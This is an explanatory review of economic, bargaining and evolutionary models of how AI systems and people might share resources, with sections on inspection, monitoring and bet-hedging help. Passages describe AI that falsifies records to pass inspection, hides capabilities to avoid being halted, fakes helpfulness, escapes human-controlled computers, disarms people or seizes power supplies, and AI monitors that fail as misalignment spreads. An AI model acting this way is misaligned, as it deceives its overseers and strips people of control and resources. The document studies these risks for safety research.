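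### Inspection, records and culling

If people scrapped surplus machines at random to keep the total at the efficient level of 1, variants that make 1.1 copies would still displace the originals at the same pace, since scrapping would affect both equally. But the damage would be much smaller, because the variants could no longer crowd everyone out. Once all the machines were variants, people would consume 0.9 instead of nothing. The next variant might make 1.2 copies and leave people 0.8, and later ones could leave them even less, so random scrapping would slow the loss but not end it.

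Combining culling with inspection works better. Suppose inspectors set a permanent limit of 1.1 on the readings, destroy every batch above it, and also scrap surplus machines at random. In the detection table, the growth factor is highest near 1.01 copies, so a machine that copies itself more than that loses more offspring than it gains. Selection would bring the population to about 1.01 copies and keep it there. People would consume 0.99 forever, with the same imperfect readings that lead to zero consumption in the theorem.

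Ely and Szentes do not consider this outcome because it is not a market equilibrium. In their equilibria, every machine that firms make must be used, so only the efficient economy and the empty one are possible. A regulator can make this third outcome possible by destroying surplus machines. That makes the theorem much less alarming as a forecast, but it is still a reason to worry about relying on prices to remove surplus machines.

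Keeping records would also help buyers detect variants. Buyers in the model judge a machine only by its latest reading, but averaging many readings from a line of variants would cancel most of the error and leave the deviation, which is in the same direction every time. With errors up to 0.1, the average of a hundred readings is typically off by only 0.004, so an excess of 0.01 would begin to stand out thousands of cycles before the variant took over.

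That requires knowing which machine descends from which. The September 2025 version of *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh's survey of open questions for economists, discussed the model as a "stark failure" of the theorem that competitive markets are efficient. The shorter December version omits this discussion, but both versions point out that AI agents have no equivalent of the identity and registration systems that people and firms rely on. Both suggest that agents might need licences for some kinds of work. They also warn that agents might erase or falsify their own records, and cite a model by the economist Harry Pei in which cooperation among long-lived players always breaks down when they can do this.

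Falsified records are a problem for the fixed limit as well. The model assumes that machines differ only in how much they copy and that their readings are accurate apart from random error. A variant that made 1.5 copies but showed a reading of 1 would pass every inspection. Ely and Szentes expect more complex software to have more ways to invade, and concealment is an obvious one. It would lower the inspectors' catchability, as the term is used in harvesting models.

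People might use AI systems as inspectors because there would be too much for them to check by themselves. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this could create false confidence, since a checker built like the system it checks will tend to have the same blind spots. Their own model measures the harm from unchecked AI work as

(1 − τ)(1 − s) × L,

where L is the amount of AI labour, s is the share that people can verify and τ is alignment on a scale from 0 to 1. With 1,000 units of labour, alignment of 0.8 and 90 percent verified, 20 units go to work that looks useful but isn't. If people can verify only half, it is 100. That waste competes with human consumption for the same resources.

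In this formula, a small increase in checking always reduces waste slightly. Ely and Szentes get a much starker result because deviations are inherited, so an unchecked machine in their economy wastes some electricity and also leaves descendants that waste more. Catalini and colleagues also let alignment decline over time when AI outpaces human checking, but investment in verification can offset the decline.

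### Who does the copying

The model depends most on the assumption that each machine uploads its own code to the machines it builds, so an error in one passes to all its descendants. If people instead installed every copy from a master version they kept themselves, an error would last one generation. They would not need to understand the software, because they could compare each copy with the master bit by bit and immediately find any difference.

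Periodically replacing every machine with a clean copy would achieve much the same. In the opaque economy, variants that make 1.1 copies are only about 1.4 percent of machines after 100 cycles, so a reset then would keep people's losses under 0.2 percent. A variant that made 1.5 copies would reach half the population in 34 cycles, so resets would have to be more frequent or be combined with inspections that catch fast-copying variants.

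Neither method works if machines improve their software as they build new machines. Each generation is then meant to differ from the last, so comparing it with the master copy shows only that something has changed. People could refuse all changes, but they would lose the improvements, and a competitor who accepted changes might do better.

Selection can also fail because copying is too unreliable. The variant with 1.01 copies multiplies by 1.005 a cycle. If one in a hundred of its copies lost the deviation, it would multiply by only 0.995, and its numbers would shrink. New errors could create other variants, but the smallest advantages would be hard to pass on.

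In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry and his co-author Friederich make a related argument about AI evolution in general. They point out that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian in several respects, and they are not convinced by the current case that natural selection will make AI power-seeking. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels are more worried. In their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where the environment does the selecting. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they say Boudry agrees that uncontrolled AI evolution would be a serious threat and disputes only how close it is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have a measurable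 test for when a system has become able to evolve.

Ely and Szentes' economy falls between the two scenarios. People select machines as a breeder would, by choosing which ones to buy and power, but the machines reproduce themselves. The breeders fail because their information is slightly imprecise and they have given up every other means of control.

### Costs, contracts and the plug

The economist Tyler Cowen complained in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) that arguments about AI evolution lacked a formal model. Ely and Szentes released a draft within months, and Cowen suggested three changes to it in Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

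One option was to let costs rise as machines multiply, making it harder for them to keep reproducing. Costs already rise to some extent in the model, because the supply of electricity is fixed and each extra machine adds less output than the one before. This caps the number of machines at three in the example, but people get nothing at the cap. Rising costs would help only if they fell more heavily on the variants than on the originals.

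Another suggestion was to consider variants that reproduce at the expense of other machines instead of people. The variant with 1.1 copies already competes with other machines for electricity, and people lose because those machines were making their goods. People would be safe only if the machines that lost out had been of no use to them.

Cowen also suggested contracts that reward machines for good behaviour, instead of only destroying the bad ones. Rewards would have no effect in this model, because it represents machines as fixed numbers that do not respond to incentives. The suggestion is much more promising for AI systems that pursue goals and can anticipate a reward.

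The model's conclusion that human consumption falls to zero has a simpler weakness. It assumes that electricity has no use except to run machines, so its owners lose nothing by supplying it at a price of zero. Suppose they could heat their homes with it instead, and that this was worth 0.3 to them. Once machines paid less than 0.3 for electricity, each owner would do better to use it for heating, and nobody would have to organise a boycott. Consumption would fall from 1 to about 0.3, the level people would have had without the machines, and stay there.

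As long as people control the machines' power supply and can switch them off, market changes can wipe out people's gains from the machines but can't leave them with less than they could produce on their own. People would lose that guarantee if the machines had their own power stations or could no longer be switched off.

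## Bargaining models: what the weaker party keeps

Once people can no longer shut down the AI systems they depend on, they may be worse off if cooperation breaks down than if they had never had the systems. Bargaining theory covers such situations by predicting how two parties split the gains from cooperating when each has something to fall back on. The theory applies even if the parties never negotiate, as long as each can help or hurt the other and the split depends on what would happen if they stopped cooperating.

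### Splitting the gains

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that two rational parties would choose the split that maximizes the product of their gains. Each party's gain counts from its disagreement point, which is what it has left if bargaining fails. A later version weights the gains by bargaining power, so that people and an AI would maximize

(h − h₀)¹⁻ᵖ × (a − a₀)ᵖ.

Here h is what people get, a is what the AI gets, and h₀ and a₀ are their disagreement points. The AI's bargaining power, p, runs from 0 to 1 and reflects advantages such as patience and speed. If the two sides are dividing a fixed total, each receives its disagreement point plus a share of the remainder in proportion to its power.

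Take the people from the earlier example, who had 100 before AI and would have 50 if talks broke down. Suppose that the two sides can produce 300 together and that the AI could produce 150 alone. The first row below shows what people would get. The other rows change what happens if talks fail:

| If talks fail | People get, with equal power | People get, if the AI has 90% of the power |
|---|---|---|
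| People have 50, AI has 150 | 100 | 60 |
| People have 100, AI has 150 | 125 | 105 |
| People have 50, AI has 50 | 150 | 70 |

In the second row, people would lose nothing in a breakdown, so even a very powerful AI has to offer them more than they had before. In the third row, people can do 100 worth of damage to the AI, which helps them a great deal when the sides are evenly matched but only slightly when they are not.

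### While the AI still needs people

Mohseni applies this theory to humanity and the whole population of AI systems, which divide one unit of resources between them. The AI's capability is how much it achieves toward its own goals with the resources it keeps. Its independence, as before, is the fraction of this that it could achieve without people. If bargaining breaks down, people can lose some of what they had before AI, and the AI can lose some of what it could otherwise achieve. Alignment is the weight the AI gives to human well-being, from 0 if it cares only about its own goals to 1 if it cares only about people.

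Human well-being is 1 − e⁻ˢˣ, where x is the human share of resources and s is how productive those resources are in human hands. Before AI, people held all the resources and s was 1, which gives a well-being of 0.63. If AI raises s to 4, people reach 0.63 with a quarter of the resources, and any larger share leaves them better off than before.

An AI with an alignment of zero pays people only for what they add. At an independence of 0.6, it could achieve 60 percent of its potential by keeping all the resources and working alone. With human help it is fully productive, so it still comes out ahead after giving people anything up to 40 percent. People need only 25 percent, which leaves room for a deal. At an independence of 0.8, the AI would give up at most 20 percent, and no deal can restore people to their old position. The dividing line is 0.75:

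| AI independence | Largest share the AI would give | Human well-being at that share, relative to before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 150% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 137% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 100% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 52% |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Capability does not affect these limits. An AI a hundred times as capable would achieve a hundred times as much both with people's help and without it.

Bargaining power determines how close people get to the limit. An AI with nearly all the power would give people only enough to keep them working or what they could get by refusing, whichever is more. Suppose 5 percent of the resources is enough to keep people working, and a breakdown in bargaining would leave them with half their old well-being. A 5 percent share would leave them with only 29 percent of their old well-being, so they would refuse any offer that left them with less than half. They would get that half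 and no more, even if the AI could do nothing without them.

Mohseni tested more than 16,000 combinations of values. A deal that would benefit both sides existed in 62 percent of them, but bargaining produced such a deal in only 37 percent. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities. He also modeled a path on which AI gains capability, independence and bargaining power together. People needed a third of the resources on this path, so a good deal was possible until independence reached 0.67. But bargaining left them worse off than before once independence reached about 0.34, when the AI had almost 60 percent of the bargaining power.

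### Leverage that lasts

AI systems that compete for human partners would bid people's share up toward the limits in the table, but not past them. Competition among people lowers that share. Suppose AI systems would pay up to 200 for technicians, and two countries can supply them. Each country had 100 before AI and would have 50 without a contract. One asks for 120, the other offers 110, and they keep undercutting each other down to 50, because the AI systems still need technicians but can get them from either country.

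Suppliers keep their leverage only if nobody can undercut them, as with a cartel or the sole maker of an essential part. In one of Mohseni's examples, the 5 percent of people who control what the AI depends on stay better off than before until its independence passes 0.92, even if it does not care about them. Everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 to do so when independence is only 0.5. The gap arises because the example assumes that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from a breakdown.

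People also have leverage if they can do damage. To bargain for a quarter of the resources against a fully independent AI, they would have to be able to destroy more than a quarter of its potential output. If they can destroy 5 units, that is half of what an AI with a capability of 10 can produce, but only a twentieth of what one with a capability of 100 can. An AI that tolerated people only because of this threat would be better off without them, so it would have a lasting reason to disarm them.

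### How much care is enough

If a fully independent AI has nothing to fear from people, they have to rely on its caring about them. With a capability of 10, leaving people a quarter of the resources costs the AI 2.5 units of its own goals and gives people a well-being of 0.63. At an alignment of α, this is worthwhile to the AI only if

0.63α > 2.5(1 − α),

which requires an alignment of at least 0.80. At a capability of 100, the same quarter costs 25 units and the minimum rises to 0.975. If the AI also has all the bargaining power, the requirements are 0.87 and 0.985.

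The exact figures depend on how the model converts the AI's goals and human well-being into common units, so engineers could not use them as a target for a real system. The more informative result is that the alignment people need approaches 1 as capability grows.

### Promises from a rising power

Today's terms may not last if one side is growing stronger. Suppose people now receive 120 a year and can still halt AI development. Further development would raise the total from 300 to 1,000, and the AI promises people 200 a year after that. Both sides would gain. But by then the AI would be strong enough to pay only 60, and nobody could make it keep its promise. People who foresee this will halt development, and both sides will lose the extra output.

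Moderate alignment can make this worse. In an example Mohseni computed, people halted development at a loss to both sides in 65 percent of future situations when alignment was zero and in 86 percent when it was 0.8. An AI that cares somewhat about people offers better terms today, so they have more to lose by letting it grow. The problem disappeared only at an alignment of about 0.995.

A policy of halting any highly capable AI would give such systems a reason to hide what they can do, whether or not they were aligned. Tests would then fail to show people when to halt a system, and hiding its abilities would not prove that it had bad intentions. Once people have lost control, they cannot halt the AI, so any arrangement that binds it has to be in place before then.

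Aligned AI systems also have to survive competition with misaligned ones. Suppose aligned systems leave people a quarter of the resources, while misaligned systems leave nothing and use what they keep to grow faster. If monitors catch half of the misaligned systems and confiscate 40 percent of their resources, misaligned systems lose 20 percent on average. This is less than the 25 percent that aligned systems give up, so misaligned systems spread. If monitors confiscated 60 percent instead, the average loss would be 30 percent, and misaligned systems would die out if they started out rare. Some plants penalize unhelpful bacteria in much the same way.

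If the monitors come from the same AI population, they become less reliable as misalignment spreads. With the 60 percent penalty, misaligned systems die out if they make up less than a sixth of the population and take over if they make up more. One generous system could not compensate for the rest, because the more it gave to people, the less it would have left for its own growth.

Mohseni's misaligned systems should be fairly easy to spot because they leave people nothing. A system that left 24 percent instead of 25 would gain less but be much harder to catch, which is how small deviations escaped in Ely and Szentes' economy. Monitoring is therefore probably harder than Mohseni's rule suggests.

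### What Mohseni assumes

The model shows what follows if AI becomes independent, but not whether it will. Mohseni assumes that AI becomes more independent and gains bargaining power as it grows more capable. He also assumes that people come to have more to lose from a breakdown, while the AI has less to lose relative to what it can achieve. If new tasks for people keep appearing, the AI's independence might never get close to 1.

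The result about competition also depends on the assumption that systems that keep more resources spread at the expense of those that keep less. The claim that people need almost perfect alignment depends on the assumption that AI goals are insatiable, meaning that as capability grows, the value of extra resources to the AI rises without limit relative to their value to people.

### Comparative advantage

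*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, by the economics writer Noah Smith (2024), argues that people might keep well-paid work even if AI did every job better. In his example, a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value by treating a patient for an hour, or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 of value in an hour. Having the AI treat the patient would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering, so the human should do it. Economists call this comparative advantage. Smith thinks more computing power would not end the human's comparative advantage, because a richer society would also find more valuable uses for AI.

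The argument works only if something limits AI without limiting people. Computing power could do that, but energy does not, since people also need it. Suppose the energy that supports the doctor for an hour could instead make and run computers that earn $300. Whoever controls the energy would do better to use it for the computers. Smith himself compares this to what happened to horses, which could still pull things after motor vehicles arrived but took up urban land and labour that people could use more profitably.

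When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he called for laws to keep data centers from using too much of the land and energy that people need. Such laws could work while people can enforce them, but they offer little protection against AI systems that nobody controls. Smith also assumed that people own the AI and receive its profits.

*On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage either. In Mohseni's model, comparative advantage means only that independence is below 1. If independence is 0.95, human work is still worth paying for, but worth at most a twentieth of the resources, and people in the example need a quarter.

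### Trade under law

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make the most detailed case for peaceful trade with misaligned AI. They start with a game in which people and an AI each decide whether to attack. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each instead of 3,000.

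A treaty would not solve this, because a successful attack could leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing power and expect to receive it. In their model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each side has gained more from trade than the 5,000 from an attack.

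This calculation is too favourable to trade. It assumes that a party that trades for years and then attacks loses all its earlier profits and ends up with only 5,000. If the party kept those profits, trade would be better than attacking only while more than 1,667 exchanges remained. The calculation also values distant profits as much as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just raise the number of exchanges needed, but if the parties discount by more than 0.06 percent per exchange, even an endless series is worth less than 5,000. With one exchange a day, that rate is about 20 percent a year.

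War destroys resources, which gives both sides another reason for peace. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy a fifth of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each would get 40 percent on average from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each side more than that.

Peace of this kind can still leave people poorer than they were before AI. Suppose the AI has a 95 percent chance of winning the same war. It expects 76 percent from fighting, so it will not accept a peace that gives people more than 24 percent. People expect only 4 percent from fighting, so they would be wise to accept 24 percent, but they need 25 percent to be as well off as before.

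Salib and Goldstein accept that trade would not protect people from an AI that needed nothing from them, though they think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach that point. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. If it is short of chips, it benefits from paying people to maintain its servers, because that frees computing power for the search. But if it is short of energy, it does better to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

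They would also deny AI systems the right to copy or improve themselves freely, since either could upset the balance of power. Humans could do little to enforce this restriction on systems they do not control. Whether law can protect owners who have lost all other leverage is partly a historical question.

### An AI that needs nothing

An AI with no use for people may also have little reason to harm them. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) argues that as people lose influence, AIs can harm them more easily but have less reason to. Similarly, most people today have no reason to fight hunter-gatherers, but they might if hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments.

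People harm wild animals that pose no threat to them, for instance by clearing forests. Barnett expects AI to treat people better, because people can negotiate and might keep up by enhancing their own abilities. AI systems might also support a norm against harming the less capable, because more advanced systems could one day overtake them.

In a comment on Barnett's essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected that a negotiated peace with a much stronger party can amount to extortion. He argued that the stronger party can return with a larger demand, and that people would have less and less to offer. Barnett replied that people would still be no worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much wealth. He expected them to get at least a comfortable retirement, but acknowledged that he had not fully defended this view.

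Total wealth can grow while people's part of it shrinks, so extra wealth alone does not guarantee that people can live off AI. Mohseni agrees that if the AI takes nothing that people have, they keep their old standard of living even when bargaining breaks down. But an AI could lower that standard without attacking anyone, by outbidding people for land, energy and materials.

Growth could greatly reduce the share of resources needed to support people. If resources became a hundred times as productive in human hands, people would need only one percent of them to match their old position. At a capability of 100, the minimum alignment for a fully independent AI would fall from 0.975 to 0.61. An AI that did not care about people at all would still have no reason to give up the one percent. People also physically need some minimum amount of land, food and energy.

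### Goals that can be satisfied

An AI trying to find as many prime numbers as possible can always use another computer, but one trying to find only the first million will eventually have enough. If three quarters of the resources fully satisfied an AI, it would lose nothing by leaving people the rest, so the slightest concern for them would be enough to make it do so.

A less extreme change would also help. If resources did not become more valuable to the AI as its capability grew, the minimum alignment in the example would be about 0.28 at every level of capability. In the cases Mohseni tested where the AI was highly independent and powerful and people had a lot to lose, this change lowered the median minimum alignment from 0.98 to 0.51.

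Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) recommends that developers satisfy some of an AI's unintended desires if doing so takes few resources and the AI has not behaved dangerously. The essay's central example is an AI that wants to score well on its tasks and cannot yet overpower its developers. Such a deal might improve cooperation while people are still in charge, but it does not show that a more powerful AI would remain content. Forethought, a research organisation, has published a proposal to build AI systems with diminishing marginal utility, so that each additional gain matters less to them than the one before.

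Competition would put the same pressure on satiable goals as on alignment. A system that stops gathering resources once it has enough will grow more slowly than one that never stops. If AI systems can change or copy themselves without oversight, a single insatiable variant could gradually take over the resources that the satiable systems had left to people.

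## Coevolution models: when AI systems that help people spread

In the bargaining models, helpful AI systems tend to lose out because the resources they give to people cannot go toward growth. But fast growth does not always win in evolution. A lineage that doubles every year but dies out in the tenth leaves no descendants, while a slower one that survives bad years can take over. Lo and Zhao apply this idea to Butler's conjecture that machines will treat people kindly because the machines need them. In their model, AI systems multiply in normal times, and occasional failures cut many of them back at once. People can then repair the systems that have helped them, so helping people insures a system against these failures.

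For this to work, people only need to be able to refuse repairs. A technician could do that even if she had no way to direct the systems or switch them off. If people repair helpful systems more often, those systems become more common, even if they don't understand the arrangement. This assumes that AI systems evolve by natural selection at all.

### Helping as insurance

The model counts AI in copies, each using the same amount of computing power. Copies that share software and training form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts between three months and a year.

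In each generation, a copy either helps people or uses all its output to make more copies. Helping takes a fraction c of its output. A failure, such as a flaw in the shared software or a break in the power supply, then hits the whole lineage with probability p. Copies survive a failure only if people restore them or they recover by themselves.

Suppose failures come once in fifty generations and helping costs 10 percent. People restore every helpful copy and no others, and no copy can recover alone. The table follows five lineages through 49 normal generations and a failure. Sizes are relative to the lineage with no helpers, just before the failure:

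| Share of copies that help | Size before the failure | Size after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.78 | 0.039 |
| 20% | 0.37 | 0.074 |
| 50% | 0.081 | 0.040 |
| 100% | 0.006 | 0.006 |

The lineage with no helpers is the largest until the failure destroys it. The all-helper lineage loses nothing in the failure, but by then it is tiny. The lineage in which a fifth of the copies help ends up largest.

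Biologists call this bet hedging. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) analyses an extreme case, in which each of two behaviours succeeds only in conditions where the other fails. For example, a plant might make two types of seed, one that sprouts only in wet years and one only in dry years. If 70 percent of years are wet, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run makes 70 percent of its seeds the wet type. A lineage with only wet-year seeds would grow faster in most years but die out in the first dry one.

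### How much help selection favours

In practice, people would sometimes repair the wrong copies, and some copies would recover unaided. Let s be the probability that people repair a helpful copy, and 1 − s the probability that they repair an unhelpful one. Let a be the AI's capacity to repair itself, as a fraction of people's capacity to repair it. Lo and Zhao prove that the fastest-growing lineage has a helpful share of

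p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)a/(2s − 1),

or zero if the result is negative, and one if it is above one. They call the three terms hedge, leakage and substitution. The hedge is what the insurance is worth when people make no mistakes and AI cannot repair itself. Leakage is the protection that unhelpful copies get from people's mistakes, and substitution is the protection that AI provides for itself.

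With a 2 percent chance of failure and a 10 percent cost of helping, the formula gives:

| Accuracy of repairs | Self-repair relative to human repair | Hedge | Leakage | Substitution | Helpful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 85% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 95% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
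| 100% | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |

Repairs alone cannot raise the share above 0.2 in this example. Helping disappears if accuracy falls to about 86 percent, even if AI can't repair itself at all. It also disappears once self-repair reaches about 20 percent of human repair capacity, even with perfect accuracy. At that point AI still relies on people for most of its recovery, but failures are too rare for helping to make up for the 10 percent lost in every generation.

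If people repaired all copies alike, s would be one half and no lineage would help people, however much it depended on them. A lineage that kept hospitals running might give the world healthier repair crews, but those crews would repair its rivals too. Being needed gives people leverage in a bargain, but under natural selection it protects them only if they treat helpful systems better than unhelpful ones.

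Rewards in normal times can achieve more than repairs. If people also gave helpful copies a bonus worth 5 percent of their normal output, and always identified those copies correctly, the helpful share would double to 0.4. A 10 percent bonus would fully offset what a copy loses by helping, so every copy would help. People would gain if the extra help was worth more to them than the bonus.

### Cheaper insurance

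A lineage might also protect itself with backups, spare parts or repair robots. Suppose people identify helpers with perfect accuracy and helping takes 10 percent of a copy's output. A lineage that uses 1 percent of its total output on helping can then have a tenth of its copies help, and people will rescue that tenth. Selection favours helping if the same 1 percent, put into backups, would save fewer copies than that. If it would save more, selection favours backups and the lineage stops helping altogether.

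In this case, people lose the lineage's support all at once. With a 2 percent chance of failure, the lineage spends 2 percent of its output on insurance both before and after the switch, but afterwards none of that spending goes to people. People can delay the switch by repairing more copies or choosing them more accurately.

AI systems can stop helping people as their numbers grow, even without any new technology. Suppose people can restore the equivalent of 10,000 copies after a failure, while 1 percent of copies recover by themselves. With 10,000 copies, human repair capacity is 100 times the AI's own, and the helpful share is 0.19. With 100,000 copies, human capacity is only 10 times the AI's, and the share falls to 0.10, and helping stops altogether at a little over 200,000 copies.

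This dilution is permanent only if AI can keep growing without human repairs. In the example, growth of 10 percent in a normal generation is just enough. If growth were slower, failures would keep reducing AI numbers, and helping could return. Dilution also applies only to repairs that use up labour or parts, such as replacing burnt-out chips, because a single software patch could restore any number of copies.

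### Free riding on other people's checking

Checking whether an AI system is helpful takes time and money, but everyone can benefit from the help that this checking encourages, including people who will repair any system without checking it.

Suppose careful repairers always judge correctly and careless ones choose at random. In the example with a 2 percent chance of failure, overall accuracy stays high enough only if careful people make more than 71 percent of the repair decisions. Below that share, no lineage helps, and the careful people spend effort on checks that achieve nothing.

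Lo and Zhao treat carefulness as an inherited trait and let natural selection act on people as well. If everyone shares the benefits of checking equally, careful people have fewer descendants, and checking dies out. If careful people keep some of the benefits for themselves, checking spreads to everyone when there are more than a critical number of careful people, and dies out when there are fewer. The critical number falls as AI comes to matter more in people's lives, but checking may be gone by then.

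Natural selection among people is probably the wrong mechanism here, because habits and business practices change much faster than inherited traits. But people still have an incentive to let others do the checking. The model leaves out ways governments can deal with this, such as licensing repairers or taxing everyone to pay for inspectors. However, countries competing to sell repairs could undercut one another by checking less as well as by charging less.

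People could also lose the ability to manage without AI. Lo and Zhao suppose that keeping this ability lowers a person's number of offspring by 30 percent, but that people without it have no offspring in a generation when AI fails. If AI fails once in 500 AI generations, and each human generation spans 50 of them, selection favours keeping the ability with a probability of about 32 percent. With one failure in 5,000, that falls to about 3 percent. More reliable AI would therefore leave people less prepared for a failure.

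### Appearing to help

Repairers can reward only the help they can see, so a system might gain by faking it. Lo and Zhao study this for a period when people still control copying and can penalise systems they judge unhelpful. In their example, people misjudge one system in ten. Helping reduces a system's growth by 10 percent, faking help reduces it by 15 percent, and escaping to computers outside human control reduces it by 20 percent.

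Systems that genuinely help people spread fastest only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 percent of a system's new copies. With a weaker penalty, systems that ignore people spread fastest. With a penalty of 90 percent, systems that fake help do. They keep 85 percent of their potential growth, while a helpful system keeps 82 percent, after losing 10 percent by helping and 9 percent of the rest to mistaken penalties.

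*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different model, in which AI systems design their own successors and people decide which designs get computing power. Harris shows that the population converges on the highest reachable score if scores have an upper limit and every system has some minimum chance of founding a line of unchanged copies. If the score is the sum of real usefulness and success at deceiving evaluators, selection favours both.

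Harris suggests basing the score on objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computing task. Such tests would work well for chip design but are harder to write for honest advice.

### Enough help to survive

Even when selection favours some helping, it may not favour enough for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that the human population grows at a rate of

g + L[fb − (1 − f)d]

per generation. Here g is the growth rate without AI, and L is AI's influence, which rises with the number of AI systems per person. The helpful share is f, while b and d are the benefit from helpful activity and the damage from unhelpful activity.

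Suppose the human growth rate is 0.3 without AI, the benefit and damage are both 1, and a fifth of AI activity is helpful:

| AI's influence | Human growth rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.30 |

In the last row, the human population shrinks by about a quarter each generation, although the AI systems have changed only in number. While AI is scarce, the population keeps growing, so people could easily conclude that they were getting enough help.

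To survive, people need a helpful share of 0.35 if AI's influence cannot exceed 1, and 0.5 if it has no upper limit. With no upper limit, a share of 0.2 would be enough only if helpful activity did more than four times as much good as unhelpful activity did harm. The share people need depends on benefits and damage, while the share selection favours depends on failures and repairs, so there is no reason for the two to match.

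Lo and Zhao tested 400,000 combinations of values in which AI could not repair itself and people gave no bonuses. Selection favoured enough help in 2.4 percent of them. A bonus of 20 percent raised this share to 36.4 percent. When they instead chose favourable ranges for the chance of failure, the cost of helping, the accuracy of repairs and the share that people need, the figure rose to 99.7 percent. The ranges are illustrative and nobody has data on failures of the kind the model describes, so these figures are not probabilities.

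Lo and Zhao also assume the growth equation, rather than deriving it from the effects of AI on food, wages or land. In particular, they assume that every system that doesn't help people harms them. Competition for land and electricity could have that effect, but if unhelpful systems did no damage, people would survive even without help.

### The luck of the failures

The number of people also affects how much AI systems help them. More people can do more repairs, which makes helping them more valuable to AI lineages, and the extra help lets the human population grow further. The same feedback can speed up a population decline.

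Lo and Zhao simulated this with a 10 percent chance of failure, a 20 percent penalty for helping, 98 percent accuracy and AI systems that could partly repair themselves. People needed 32 percent of the AI systems to be helpful. Under the formula, the share reaches that level once human repair capacity is about six times the AI's own.

Two of the runs started from identical conditions. In one, five failures struck during the first human generation and held AI numbers down. The human population grew, the share of helpful AI systems passed 0.32 in the fourth generation, and people kept multiplying after that. In the other, only one failure struck in the first generation, and AI multiplied so quickly that the human population began to shrink before the share reached 0.32. Helping then fell to zero, and the human population headed toward extinction.

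People passed the threshold within ten human generations in 52 percent of 1,000 runs. That figure applies only to this starting point, and some of the other runs might have passed it later. More generally, early failures can help people by giving them time to build repair capacity. Frequent failures also increase the value of insurance, so making AI more reliable could weaken its incentive to help.

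### Machines that cannot repair themselves

People fare much better if AI cannot repair itself. In one simulation, selection favoured a helpful share of only 0.20, so the human population began to shrink as AI spread. But with fewer people to make repairs, each failure destroyed more of the AI population. Eventually the AI population collapsed, the human population recovered, and AI began to grow again.

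Lo and Zhao prove that AI of this kind cannot drive human numbers to zero if repair capacity disappears when people do and AI's influence has an upper limit. The result does not require AI to meet a threshold of helpfulness or people to be good at checking.

The simulations track the logarithm of each population, so neither population can reach zero, and a small one always recovers if conditions improve. But a real human population might fall too low to recover, as fish stocks can when they drop below a minimum viable size. Even if it recovered, the survivors would have lived through a collapse, perhaps more than once.

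### The speed of change

Most of these results assume that AI lineages switch to the best helpful share at once, but natural selection alone would be much slower. Lo and Zhao simulated AI populations that people had made helpful through penalties and rewards and then stopped controlling. The populations' helpful shares were heading for final levels between 0.20 and 0.48, but they still averaged at least 0.87 during the first human generation and typically took 12 to 45 human generations to get close to those levels. In these simulations, people could typically live well off AI for at least three centuries before its helpfulness settled at a level that might be too low.

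AI systems that learn could change much faster. In their companion paper, Lo and Zhao show that a population adapts more quickly if its members pass on what they learn, and faster still if they generate and test new versions of themselves, provided that the learning is effective enough. But if a system measures success incorrectly, more testing also takes it to the wrong goal sooner. A lineage that searched for whatever got it repaired might quickly learn to help people, or only to appear to help them.

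The results also depend on copies acting separately. If all copies in a lineage did the same thing in each generation, the lineage could not hedge by having only some copies help, and selection would favour either always helping or never helping. With a 2 percent chance of failure and a 10 percent cost, selection would favour always helping only if people were more than 99.4 percent accurate, even if AI could not repair itself.

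A lineage that could predict failures would need to help people only in the generations when a failure was coming, which is 2 percent of the time. People could prevent this selective helping by judging systems on their whole record.

Shorter generations could also reduce helping. If a generation lasted three months instead of a year and the yearly failure rate stayed the same, the chance of failure per generation would fall from 2 to 0.5 percent. If helping still cost 10 percent of output, the highest possible share would fall from 0.2 to 0.05.

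### A model with stable coexistence

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It proves that under certain conditions people and AI always settle into the same stable state, whatever their starting point.

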